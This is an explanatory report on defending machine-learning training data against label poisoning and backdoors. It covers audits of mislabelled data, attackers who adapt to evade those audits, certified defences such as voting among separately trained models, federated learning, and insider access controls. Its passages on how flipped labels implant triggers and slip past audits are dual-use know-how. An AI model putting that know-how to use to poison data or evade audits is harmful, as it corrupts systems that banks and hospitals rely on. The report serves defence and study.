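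Cats and dogs are harder because they overlap. For 265 of the dog pictures, at least half of the nearest neighbours are cats, so an attacker can relabel them as cats without the audit flagging them. No truck has that many deer among its neighbours. Dey and Islam also tested attacks that make cats pass as dogs and cars pass as trucks, where 82 cats and 72 cars have at least half their nearest neighbours in the other class. After the audit, the attacks on all three overlapping pairs still succeeded about 24% of the time, regardless of these counts. A few points of the figure for dogs passing as cats are ordinary mistakes, because a model trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. The audit stopped the attack on trucks, but this was the only pair without overlap, so it is weak evidence that audits stop every attack on classes that do not overlap.

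### Better scores, worse models

The audit with the best detection score may not protect the model best. On dogs and cats, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and the prototype audit 0.951. But when each was used to delete 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. AUROC measures how well an audit ranks all 50,000 images, including the tens of thousands that nobody would delete. Only the top-ranked images are deleted, and the prototype audit placed far more of the flipped labels among them.

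Measuring the top of the list instead is better but not enough. A refined version of the neighbour test ranked the flips more accurately by both measures but still left a slightly stronger backdoor on both pairs tested. Dey and Islam conclude that a defender should judge an audit by the retrained model. Researchers can do this easily in a laboratory because they know the trigger. A bank that doesn't know the attacker's goal can only plant its own false labels in a copy of the data and see how much of their effect survives the audit.

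The audits' ranking changed again when the attacker knew which one the defender used. The researchers gave an attacker the defender's scoring program and let it flip only labels that would score below a limit. The prototype audit, which was the best against an attacker who did not know about the audit, then found 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test's score moves in steps because it counts neighbours, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustment. But using a test the attacker had not prepared for did not reliably produce a safer model.

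An audit can still restrict an attacker who evades it, because the labels that can be flipped without raising suspicion are often less useful to the attack. In the truck attack, even a loose limit on the suspicion score cut the success rate from 99.9% to 1.7% before the defender had deleted anything. The attack on dogs weakened more gradually. These figures are somewhat favourable to the defence, since the attacker could choose which images to relabel but not which false label to give them. The study also covers only one image collection, one type of network and one working trigger.

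### Tables of loans and patients

DINOv2 suited this task unusually well because it had been trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10. A simple vote among nearest neighbours in its feature space gives the right class 96.3% of the time. Dey and Islam warn that medical scans, which they did not test, may not cluster by class in the same way. Tabular data is a harder case, because columns differ between banks or hospitals and there is no established general encoder comparable to DINOv2.

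A bank can run the neighbour test on the feature columns, which no label has influenced. But similar borrowers can have different true outcomes. Suppose 200 past borrowers have identical features and 10 of them defaulted. Each defaulter has 199 identical neighbours, 190 of whom repaid, so the share with a different label is d = 190/199, or 0.95, and the test flags all ten correct labels. If an insider changes one of the ten to "repaid", its d falls to 9/199, or 0.05, and the test doesn't flag it. If the bank then deleted every flagged record, it would remove the other nine defaults and leave only records labelled "repaid".

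Recent comparisons on tabular data are less encouraging than those on images. Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher (2025) tested 20 methods in *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data*. Most did best when 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong, and the best filters then found around 80% of the errors, with 58% to 65% of their flags correct. A filter that finds 80% of the errors when 25% of the labels are wrong, with 60% of its flags correct, also flags about 18% of the correct records. If it kept those rates on 100,000 loans of which an insider had altered 30, it would find 24 of the altered loans and wrongly flag nearly 18,000 others. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the altered loans.

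In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) compared eight detectors on tables that included census, genetic and other medical data. They put the false labels on the records that were hardest for a simple model to classify, which human annotators also tend to mislabel. No detector was best on every table. Those based on a model's predictions generally did well, the neighbour test did moderately well, and methods that look for unusual features without considering the label found few of the false labels. A system that chose a mixture of detectors for each table did about as well on average as confident learning alone. Results were least stable when few labels were wrong, as in a targeted attack.

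Deleting flagged records may not be justified even when their labels are wrong. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, ran three detectors on 870,514 apps. The label recorded whether an app had disappeared from the store, which doesn't reliably show whether Google had removed it for breaking the rules. Deleting the flagged apps never improved the model, and performance fell further as more apps were deleted. One reason may be that the test labels had the same flaw, so a model that had learned the flaw scored better. However, Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, found that selectively cleaned data produced more accurate classifiers than larger, noisier data. Whether deletion helps seems to depend on the data,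 so a bank can't assume that it will.

Checking records against a second type of data may help more than using a more sophisticated test. *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (2025) looked for errors in four sets of online shop listings. In most cases, combining the table with the product pictures was key to finding errors that involved both, though the methods remained limited on realistic data with many rare items. By analogy, a hospital could check recorded diagnoses against scans, and a bank could check recorded loan defaults against bank statements.

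### Correct records that look wrong

All these audits flag a label when it differs from the labels of similar records, but many correct labels from small groups also differ. Like TRIM, an audit can therefore delete the correct records of patients with unusual needs, such as those with a rare gene variant that the table doesn't record.

Direct measurements of this harm are scarce and come from related problems. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that removes training examples to protect privacy, using coloured handwritten digits with a majority and a minority subgroup in each class. The filter marked minority examples for removal more often, and the model became less accurate for those subgroups. The paper attributes this to memorisation. A network can learn common examples from one another but has to memorise rare ones, which the filter then removes.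 A flipped label also has to be memorised, so an audit that looks for memorised records has trouble distinguishing it from a rare example. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which proposes a defence that deletes records whose loss changes unusually during training, warns that the defence may mark minority classes more often for a similar reason.

Leaving false labels in place can hurt the same people. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports that the same rate of label errors changed a model's calibration error 1.5 times as much for the minority group as for the majority. Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual rates.

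One remedy is to audit each group separately. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) did this with two groups whose labels were wrong in opposite directions, and found considerably more of the errors than a single audit of everyone did. However, the organisation must know who belongs to which group, and a small group may have too few records to train a model. Separate audits are also easier to evade. If an insider has relabelled most of the defaults in one town, an audit of that town alone will treat the false labels as normal.

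A more cautious voting rule is another option. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) compared filters in which several classifiers vote on each label. Deleting a record only when all the classifiers reject its label preserved more good data than majority voting, but left more errors. They recommend the unanimous rule when data are scarce, as they are for a small group. For a high-risk system, it is safer still to review each flagged record and count the flags in each group before deleting anything.

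### A second, independent label

The alternative to statistical audits is to have a second person label the same record without seeing the first label. This doesn't depend on similar records having similar labels, so it can confirm an unusual but correct diagnosis. At two minutes per scan, rereading 50,000 scans takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one radiologist. Random spot checks take less time, but to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of 30 altered labels among 100,000, a checker must still examine about 9,500 records.

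Reviewers can only agree on a label if they share a definition. Larson and Leach had to write criteria for the document collection they reviewed before they could say which labels were wrong, because its original release never defined its categories. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) cautions that relabelling may fail to correct errors or may introduce new ones.

Second labels protect against one dishonest annotator but less well against several who cooperate. Suppose 5% of a large pool of annotators are colluding and the organisation assigns two people at random to each of 50,000 images. About 125 images (0.25%) will go to two colluders, who can agree on any label they like. They cannot choose which images they share, so a targeted attack is harder. But on an open crowdsourcing platform, one person may control many accounts, which would raise the share of colluders above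 5%. Jha and colleagues argue that colluding annotators on such platforms can easily go unnoticed because the quality of honest work varies so much.

The second person also needs independent evidence. A second radiologist can read the same scan, but a second label for a loan has to come from a source the first person could not edit, so the payment ledger can't be used if a clerk may have altered it.

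An audit can reduce the number of records that staff need to recheck. If a hospital's audit performed like the neighbour test on dogs and cats, staff would recheck 2,728 scans instead of 50,000. They could correct about 1,000 false labels and keep the 1,700 correctly labelled scans that automatic deletion would have removed. They would also miss nearly 500 flipped labels. In their experiment, Dey and Islam deleted the flagged images instead of correcting them, and the remaining flipped labels were enough for the backdoor to work 53.6% of the time.

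## Can a model be trained to withstand tampering that nobody detects?

Some training methods limit the harm done by altered labels that an audit has missed. The strongest of these provide a certified guarantee, a mathematical proof that a particular prediction would stay the same whatever an attacker did to at most r training records. The number r varies between predictions, so a bank might learn that its decision on one applicant would stay the same if any nine labels were altered, while its decision on the next might change if even one was.

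The proof doesn't require clean data, because it shows that every training set that differs from the bank's own in at most r records would lead to the same prediction. If someone has falsified up to r labels, the true data are one of those sets, so the bank would have made the same decision without the attack. TRIM, in contrast, works only if it discards the right records.

### A vote among 50 models

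*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to get such a guarantee for almost any kind of model. A bank could apply the method as follows.

1. It splits its past loans into 50 parts by a fixed rule that ignores the labels, such as the last digits of the loan number.
2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. For each new applicant, all 50 models vote to approve or refuse, and the majority decides.

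Suppose 35 models vote to approve and 15 to refuse. Each past loan belongs to only one part, so an altered label can affect only one model and change at most one vote. A vote that moves from "approve" to "refuse" cuts the lead by two. After nine altered labels the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the applicant still gets the loan. A tenth could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result withstands

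r = (a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down

altered labels, or (a − b) / 2 if the bank's rule for ties favours the winner.

The proof pessimistically assumes that a single false label can make a model vote however the attacker likes, so nobody has to analyse the models. But the same part must always produce the same model, which means fixing the order of the records and any random choices in training. The parts must also stay separate, so that one false record can't influence every model. Levine and Feizi had to correct an existing program that broke this rule by scaling each part using averages from the whole data set.

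### Added and replaced records

An added or deleted record also affects only one model, provided that the rule assigns each record to a part regardless of the other records. The 35–15 vote therefore withstands nine additions or deletions. It is guaranteed to withstand only four replacements, because each counts as two changes: the old record may leave one part and the new one enter another.

To defend against attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi sort the records by their features and assign them to the parts in turn. Flipping a label doesn't change the order, but inserting a record would move every later record into the next part, so this version gives no guarantee against additions.

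A hospital could also put all the records labelled by the same annotator in one part. A 35–15 vote would then withstand nine dishonest annotators, however many labels each of them falsified. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the theorem that allows this kind of grouping. But when annotators see different patients, the models trained on their labels disagree more often, which makes the votes closer.

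### How many changes the vote withstands

Levine and Feizi tested their method on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 photographs used in the FLIP experiments. The table's last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures still had a correct, guaranteed prediction.

| Attack covered | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood for half of the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
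| Added or deleted pictures | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Added or deleted pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Added or deleted pictures | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since most predictions are wrong |
| Flipped labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flipped labels | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Flipped labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The label-flipping results are much better because the pictures can be trusted. All the models can share an encoder trained on every picture without labels, and 50 labelled pictures per model are then enough for fairly good predictions. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so a larger guarantee requires more models with less data each.

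On an easier task, telling handwritten ones from sevens, a special version of the method guaranteed that every correct prediction (95.5% of the test set) would stay the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were flipped. Presumably the two digits look so different that the features alone are almost enough to separate them. Good and bad borrowers are harder to tell apart, so a bank should expect far smaller guarantees.

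There may be a limit to what any defence can achieve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n records to get a case right, a data set of N records can tolerate a number of false ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, voting among models that learn efficiently is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture also implies less protection for rare groups, because few records concern them and a learner therefore needs a larger data set to get their cases right.

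### Guarantees for drug doses

Models that predict numbers rarely agree exactly, so a majority vote doesn't work for them. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead take the median of the models' predictions and guarantee that it stays within chosen limits (*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, 2022).

Suppose a hospital trains 51 dosing models on separate parts of its records and uses their median recommendation. For one patient, 40 of the models recommend at most 35 mg of warfarin a week. The median is the 26th value in order of size, so it stays at or below 35 mg as long as at least 26 models do. An altered label can push only one model over the limit, so the median stays at or below 35 mg with up to 40 − 26 = 14 altered labels. The hospital can do the same calculation for a minimum dose and use the smaller of the two results.

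In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to half of the test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupted, and up to 30% of the predictions when 4% of the data was. They also tried using each record in several models, an idea from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). They say this helps classification only slightly, and that it generally takes several times as many models to do better than training each model on a separate part of the data.

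### Drowning the attack in noise

Randomised smoothing over labels gives a different kind of guarantee by deliberately adding noise to the labels. The defender imagines training a model on every possible noisy copy of the data, where each label has been flipped with a small probability q, and uses the answer that most of these models would give. Because every label is already slightly unreliable, altering one more makes little difference to that answer.

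Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a guarantee. If p is the probability that a model trained on a noisy copy gives the winning answer, a yes-or-no prediction withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q)))

When p is 99%, the formula guarantees protection against 0 flips if q is 10%, 4 if q is 30% and 19 if q is 40%. But more noise makes the models worse and less likely to agree, which lowers p. A more laborious calculation in the same paper guarantees protection against about twice as many flips.

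Training thousands of models on noisy copies would take a lot of computation, and even thousands may not be enough to prove the near-unanimity that large guarantees require. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training so many models by using a linear model on features fixed in advance. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so they can calculate a bound on p directly, in about the time an ordinary prediction takes. The main drawback is the restriction to linear models. The method also loses some accuracy, scoring 94.5% on ones and sevens, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

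The benefit was clearest on a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. An attacker who could flip 23 labels, choosing a new set of flips for each test picture, could change the undefended model's prediction on more than 99% of them. The smoothed model classified 81.3% of the test pictures correctly with a guarantee that the same attacker could not change those predictions. On CIFAR-10, it withstood 175 flips for half of the test pictures, while voting withstands more than twice as many.

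*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends smoothing to more general training methods. It uses the mathematics of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the result.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

The basic formula assumes that one false label can change any model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and changing any one model's vote takes at least 20 altered labels. The formula guarantees the result against only two altered labels. But an attacker would have to change three votes to force a tie, which takes at least 60 labels, so the result withstands 59.

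In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) train each model on a separate part of the data, calculate how many flipped labels each can withstand, and combine the results. With one type of model on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median guarantee of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Some predictions from a different model, trained on all the data, withstood 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Splitting the data finely may therefore be unnecessary if the model is already hard to mislead.

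These figures don't quite beat the earlier ones. The median of 219 covers only correctly classified pictures, whereas Levine and Feizi's 392 covers the whole test set. The new proofs are also exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks only approximate. Gosch and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, say that the newer method loses some accuracy. They still cite the 392 flips as the example of what voting can achieve on images.

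Other recent work addresses cases where voting is impractical. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify ordinary training, without splitting the data or adding noise, by solving for the worst possible attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier method of this type worked only with a few hundred training records.

Voting becomes less accurate when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues tested it on predicting the subjects of scientific papers linked by citations. With the data split into 80 parts, each model had about ten labels for seven subjects, and accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. They restored it to around 80% by having each model predict the labels of more papers from its own labels and the links between papers. This method depends on linked papers usually sharing a subject, and a hospital's patients may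 have no comparable links.

Starting from a large pre-trained model can also help. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts such models to new tasks with a handful of examples. On one image collection, 96% of predictions were correct and guaranteed to stay so even if three of the examples were poisoned.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes between a guarantee that a language model's text won't change at all and a guarantee that an attacker can't make it produce a particular harmful output. The second is often easier to give. Suppose 50 models vote on a dose, with 35 for 5 mg, 14 for 10 mg and 1 for 50 mg. An attacker could make 10 mg win by changing 11 votes, but would have to change at least 17 to make 50 mg win. Ghitu and Wicker obtained guarantees of this kind for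 an AI agent's calls to other software when an attacker could alter up to 0.5% of the training data.

### Guarantees compared with real attacks

A guarantee against 392 flips covers 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels. FLIP worked reliably only from about 500 flips upwards. Attacks that add whole pictures exceed the guarantee by much more. One backdoor used 125 poisoned pictures, while voting is guaranteed to withstand only nine for half of the test set. An attack that exceeds the guarantee can still fail. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, splitting and voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

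Small targeted attacks look like a better match, but they can most easily harm groups near the boundary between approval and refusal, where votes also tend to be close. A 27–23 vote withstands only one altered label. The bank at least knows which decisions are this fragile and can have someone check them against verified records.

Voting can also protect against backdoors. An application with a trigger gets its own vote and its own guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this works only if the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

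A guaranteed prediction can still be wrong. If a bank splits 100,000 loans into 50 parts and trains a model on each, a group of 200 similar borrowers will have only about four loans in each part. No model can learn the group's true risk from four loans, so all 50 may base their predictions for its members on other borrowers' records and make the same mistake. The proof would then show only that this wrong prediction would stay the same if 24 labels were altered.

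The guarantee also covers one prediction at a time. A bank can add up how many of its decisions would survive nine altered labels, but the proof gives no assurance about the rest. Nor does it cover these kinds of attack:

- **The splitting rule.** Someone who can change the rule after seeing the data can spread a few false records across many models.
- **The code.** An engineer who changes the definition of default makes one edit but may alter thousands of labels across all the parts. Sabotaging the training program could likewise affect all the models at once.
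- **Shared components.** If the encoder contains a hidden fault, every model inherits it.
- **The test set.** False test labels don't invalidate the proof for a prediction, but they can make a bad model look accurate enough to use.

### Hospitals that cannot inspect one another's labels

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together without sharing their patients' records. A server sends the current model to each hospital, the hospitals train it further on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. They repeat this for many rounds. No hospital can audit another's labels, so one dishonest employee could corrupt a model that all of them use.

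Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Suppose five hospitals propose to change one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10. The average is −1.16, so the dishonest hospital reverses the direction of the change. The median is 1.0, as is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, Krum, uses only the update closest to most of the others.

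These rules work best when honest participants send similar updates. A children's hospital may send unusual ones because its patients are unusual, and the server could reject them as an attack. If the server tolerates such differences, a careful attacker can keep malicious updates within the same range.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, tried to solve this by learning what honest updates look like. For the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server assumes nobody is attacking. It compares the directions of the updates, sorts the participants into two clusters and treats the denser one as honest. It records how similar the updates in that cluster usually are, and later rejects any update whose similarity is too far outside the normal range.

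The GShield experiments used 50 simulated participants, of whom 5% to 25% relabelled all their examples of one class as another. On one set of network traffic data, with 25% attackers and five safe rounds, the shared model recognised 77% of the targeted class with GShield. It recognised less than 1% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or a more elaborate defence called FLAME. The advantage was much smaller on pictures of clothing, where the model recognised 92% with GShield and 81% to 89% with the other defences.

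The results for the older rules are also erratic. On the traffic data, the model trained with the trimmed mean recognised 15% of the targeted class when 5% of participants were attackers, but 76% when 10% were. The comparison shows that GShield can help, but it is too unstable to show by how much.

GShield's assumption that the early rounds are free of attacks is a more serious weakness. If a hospital's labels were already false when the project began, they would help define what counts as normal. GShield also requires an honest server and provides no certified guarantee. Its inventors leave attackers who cooperate with each other or adapt to the defence for future work.

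To withstand undetected tampering, hospitals could each train their own model and let the models vote. If nine hospitals vote 8 to 1 on a scan, three dishonest hospitals could not change the result, even by falsifying every label they have. The drawback is that each model learns only from its own hospital's patients.

### When the price is worth paying

The amount of computing required depends mostly on the type of model. On CIFAR-10, training 50 models on shared features took about 47 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and 1,000 models took about five and a half hours, not counting the encoder. A bank that uses logistic regression could train 50 models in far less time. For a language model, generating text requires the most computing, because every model has to vote on the text as it is written. Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an unsolved problem. Retraining only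 part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

The loss of accuracy is harder to accept in a high-risk system, because it harms people even if nobody attacks. The loss was small for images when the models used a good encoder, but large when each model had to learn everything from its own part of the training data. It is likely to be largest for patients with rare conditions, since splitting the data leaves few of them in each part.

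Drug dosing is probably the best candidate among the applications discussed so far. A wrong dose can kill, pharmacists can say which range is safe, and dosing models are usually small enough to train 51 times. A hospital could compare the median prediction of the 51 models with its ordinary model's prediction on patients whose doses have been verified, including those with unusual needs, and adopt the median if it is nearly as accurate. For a disease with only a few hundred labelled cases, the same money would be better spent having a second doctor check every label.

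## Which access rules and records stop or expose an insider?

Voting among separately trained models gives no protection if an engineer can change the definition of default for all of them at once, so an organisation also has to control who can change its labels and code. Passwords and locked networks keep out most outsiders, but an insider who falsifies a label uses a valid account, opens a record that is part of their work, and makes the kind of change that colleagues make every day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also counts people whose access has ended as insiders, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

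According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI developers admit that they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as staff working with a foreign intelligence service. A clerk with a grudge is less capable, and the table shows how five common rules would restrict one at the bank.

| Rule | What it means at the bank | Attack it blocks | Attack it leaves open |
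|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Staff can change only the records their current job requires | An annotator edits the whole loan table | A clerk falsifies cases they are entitled to edit |
| Separation of duties | Different people label loans, train the model and test it | An engineer alters the training labels and the test labels to match | Two of these people cooperate |
| Second-person approval | A label change enters the training data only after a colleague confirms it | A clerk quietly turns a default into "repaid" | The colleague approves without looking, or is an accomplice |
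| Random assignment | Software decides who labels or reviews each case | An annotator picks the records most useful to the attack | An annotator falsifies suitable cases that happen to arrive |
| Recusal | Staff can't handle records about themselves, relatives or friends | A clerk erases their own default | An engineer relabels strangers with a similar profile |

### Least privilege and separation of duties

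Under least privilege, an annotator at the bank could only enter labels for assigned loans, and a data scientist could read the training table but not write to it. These rights would end when someone changed teams. The Beijing company whose engineer deleted its training data had left his old rights in place.

*MemSentry* (2026) simulated what happens when an insider has wider rights. The simulated system protects AI agents' stored memory: it accepts each proposed change, holds it for review or quarantines it. When a verified insider had no rights over any of the 20 components, the system held every change that needed review. When the insider had rights over all 20, it held 91% of those changes with the best of four text classifiers and only 3% with the worst. It never quarantined any of the insider's changes, because its risk formula treated a verified employee as fully trustworthy. The simulation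 doesn't involve labels, but a bank could easily make the same mistake in its loan database.

Least privilege can't stop people from misusing rights they need. Separation of duties limits the damage, because no single person controls enough steps to carry out an attack and hide it. However, an administrator who can grant themselves any right can get around both rules, so changes to access rights also need a second person's approval.

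### Approval by a second person

Checking label changes takes much less work than having two people label everything. If a bank with 100,000 loans corrects 2,000 labels a year and each check takes five minutes, the checks take about 170 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for rechecking every loan. Approval needn't slow down customer service, because the bank can correct a borrower's account at once and hold back only the training label, which nobody needs until the next retraining.

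Hospitals have long used a similar rule, under which two nurses check a medicine, with discouraging results. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these influenced checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second signature "performative at best". Some nurses thought it pointless to repeat a familiar check, and one said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Nurses also lacked time and colleagues.

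*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more favourable to double checking, reporting a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so a rule requiring independent checks remains largely untested.

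These studies concern honest mistakes, but a dishonest clerk can also invent a convincing reason for a change. A safer procedure hides the proposed label from the approver, who decides from the borrower's bank statements whether the loan defaulted. Software then compares the two answers. If an engineer changes a query, the approver needs a list of the labels that will change. The list would show, for example, that a harmless-looking change from 90 days to 120 turns 640 defaults into repaid loans.

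### Collusion

A second approver should make corruption harder because both people have to agree to it. If each had a 30% chance of accepting a bribe and they decided independently, the chance that both would accept would be 9%.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the principle in a bribery game. A briber offered money to an official, who could keep it and then return the favour at a small cost. Every completed deal cost the public more than the two players gained. In some versions, two officials decided together, and the deal failed if they couldn't agree. Corrupt deals were more common with two officials than with one. The officials' chat messages suggest that pairs were better at working out how to profit from an exchange of favours, and that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

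The game made cooperation easy because the same players stayed together for ten rounds, the officials could chat privately, and they paid a small fixed cost instead of risking discovery. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the two-person rule on the bribers instead. The rule had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Together, the experiments give little reason to trust the rule if two people always approve each other's work.

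A bank can make such partnerships harder by having software choose the approver at random. Suppose 20 people can approve changes and one is the insider's accomplice. If the attack needs three false labels, the chance that all three requests go to the accomplice is 1 in 8,000. The insider could withdraw and resubmit each request until it reaches the accomplice, but this would take 60 submissions on average, and 57 of them would go to honest approvers.

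### Random assignment and unannounced checks

The best evidence for random assignment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. A separate agency repeated randomly chosen measurements without warning, with a 20% chance of a repeat visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

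Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The new rules made false readings 80% less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The result also held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so it doesn't seem to come from using more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. An annotator also usually has no client who pays for a favourable answer. But it was a randomised trial in real workplaces, which is much stronger evidence than we have for most access rules.

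A bank could apply the idea of the unannounced visits by having a third person recheck a random fifth of all label changes. If an insider had falsified 30 labels, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 99.9%. If the insider needed to falsify only three, the chance falls to 49%.

No comparable evidence supports recusal, which is also hard to enforce because the bank has to know who its employees' relatives and friends are. It can compare addresses and ask for declarations, but a dishonest employee can leave out a name.

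### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, which almost always changes if the file does. A toy version starts with 7. For each label in turn, it multiplies the current number by 31, adds the label, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The table shows its results for five loans, before and after someone changes the second loan's label from default (1) to repaid (0).

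| Loan | Original label | Running result | Altered label | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 217 | 0 | 217 |
| 2 | 1 | 746 | 0 | 745 |
| 3 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 164 |
| 4 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 99 |
| 5 | 1 | 957 | 1 | 79 |

The hash changes from 957 to 79. Anyone who wrote down 957 can repeat the calculation and see that the data have changed, though not which label. But the toy function has only 997 possible results, so with a larger table an insider could soon find further changes that restore 957. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and is designed to make such a search impractical. Its hash of a file containing only the character 0 begins with 5feceb66, and changing that character to 1 gives a hash that begins with 6b86b273.

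A hash gives no protection if an insider can replace it along with the data. Digital signatures solve this problem. The person responsible for the dataset signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An insider without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered data.

Labels sometimes have to change for good reasons, so the bank also needs an append-only log, where staff can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Each entry records the old and new labels, who made the change, who approved it, when and why. It also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the team, such as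 its auditors.

The log serves as a provenance record, showing where each label came from and who changed it. It also reduces the number of records that a spot check must cover. If an insider falsified 30 labels after the bank first signed the data, those labels are among the 2,000 logged changes. A checker who samples from these changes needs to examine only about 190 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label, compared with 9,500 when sampling from the whole dataset.

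Signatures and logs reveal changes made to data after signing, but they can't show that a label was true when it was signed. A loan officer who enters a bad loan as repaid creates a false label with a valid signature. If an engineer alters the query that produces the training table, signing the table preserves the error, so the bank has to sign and log its queries too.

### Who should hold the reference set?

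Suppose the bank has 1,000 past loans to self-employed borrowers in one town, and 100 defaulted. An insider marks 80 of the defaults as repaid before colleagues divide the loans into training and test sets. The model learns that about 2% of these borrowers default. If 200 of the loans are in the test set, about four are labelled as defaults, which matches the model's prediction, so the model appears accurate even though about 20 actually defaulted. A reference set would reveal this only if the insider could not alter it too.

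Even a few poisoned examples in the reference set can disable a defence. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this on five defences for image models. One detector found 99.95% of the poisoned pictures in a data set when it had 100 clean reference pictures, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors reduced the attack's success rate to 12.6% with 1,000 clean pictures, but only to 81.8% when eight of them were poisoned.

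False labels did less damage. A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels reached 91.2% accuracy with 100 correct reference labels and 81.8% when 20 of them were wrong. Without this method, accuracy was 70.0%.

The reference set needs access controls even when people inspect it carefully. Zeng and colleagues found that people recognise altered labels fairly well but still miss many. According to *SAGE*, the 48 professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of the poisoned examples when an attacker had altered the pictures and left the labels correct.

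The reference set should belong to people who neither label the data nor train the model, such as the bank's internal auditors. They should take the labels from evidence that the developers can't edit, record a hash of the finished set, and give the developers only the test scores. If the developers could see the records, an insider could make sure the model got exactly those cases right. A dishonest auditor could still raise false alarms or ignore real ones, but couldn't corrupt the model without help.

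### Government guidance

The NSA published *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and a signature from whoever revises a dataset. It also recommends that developers check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the database.

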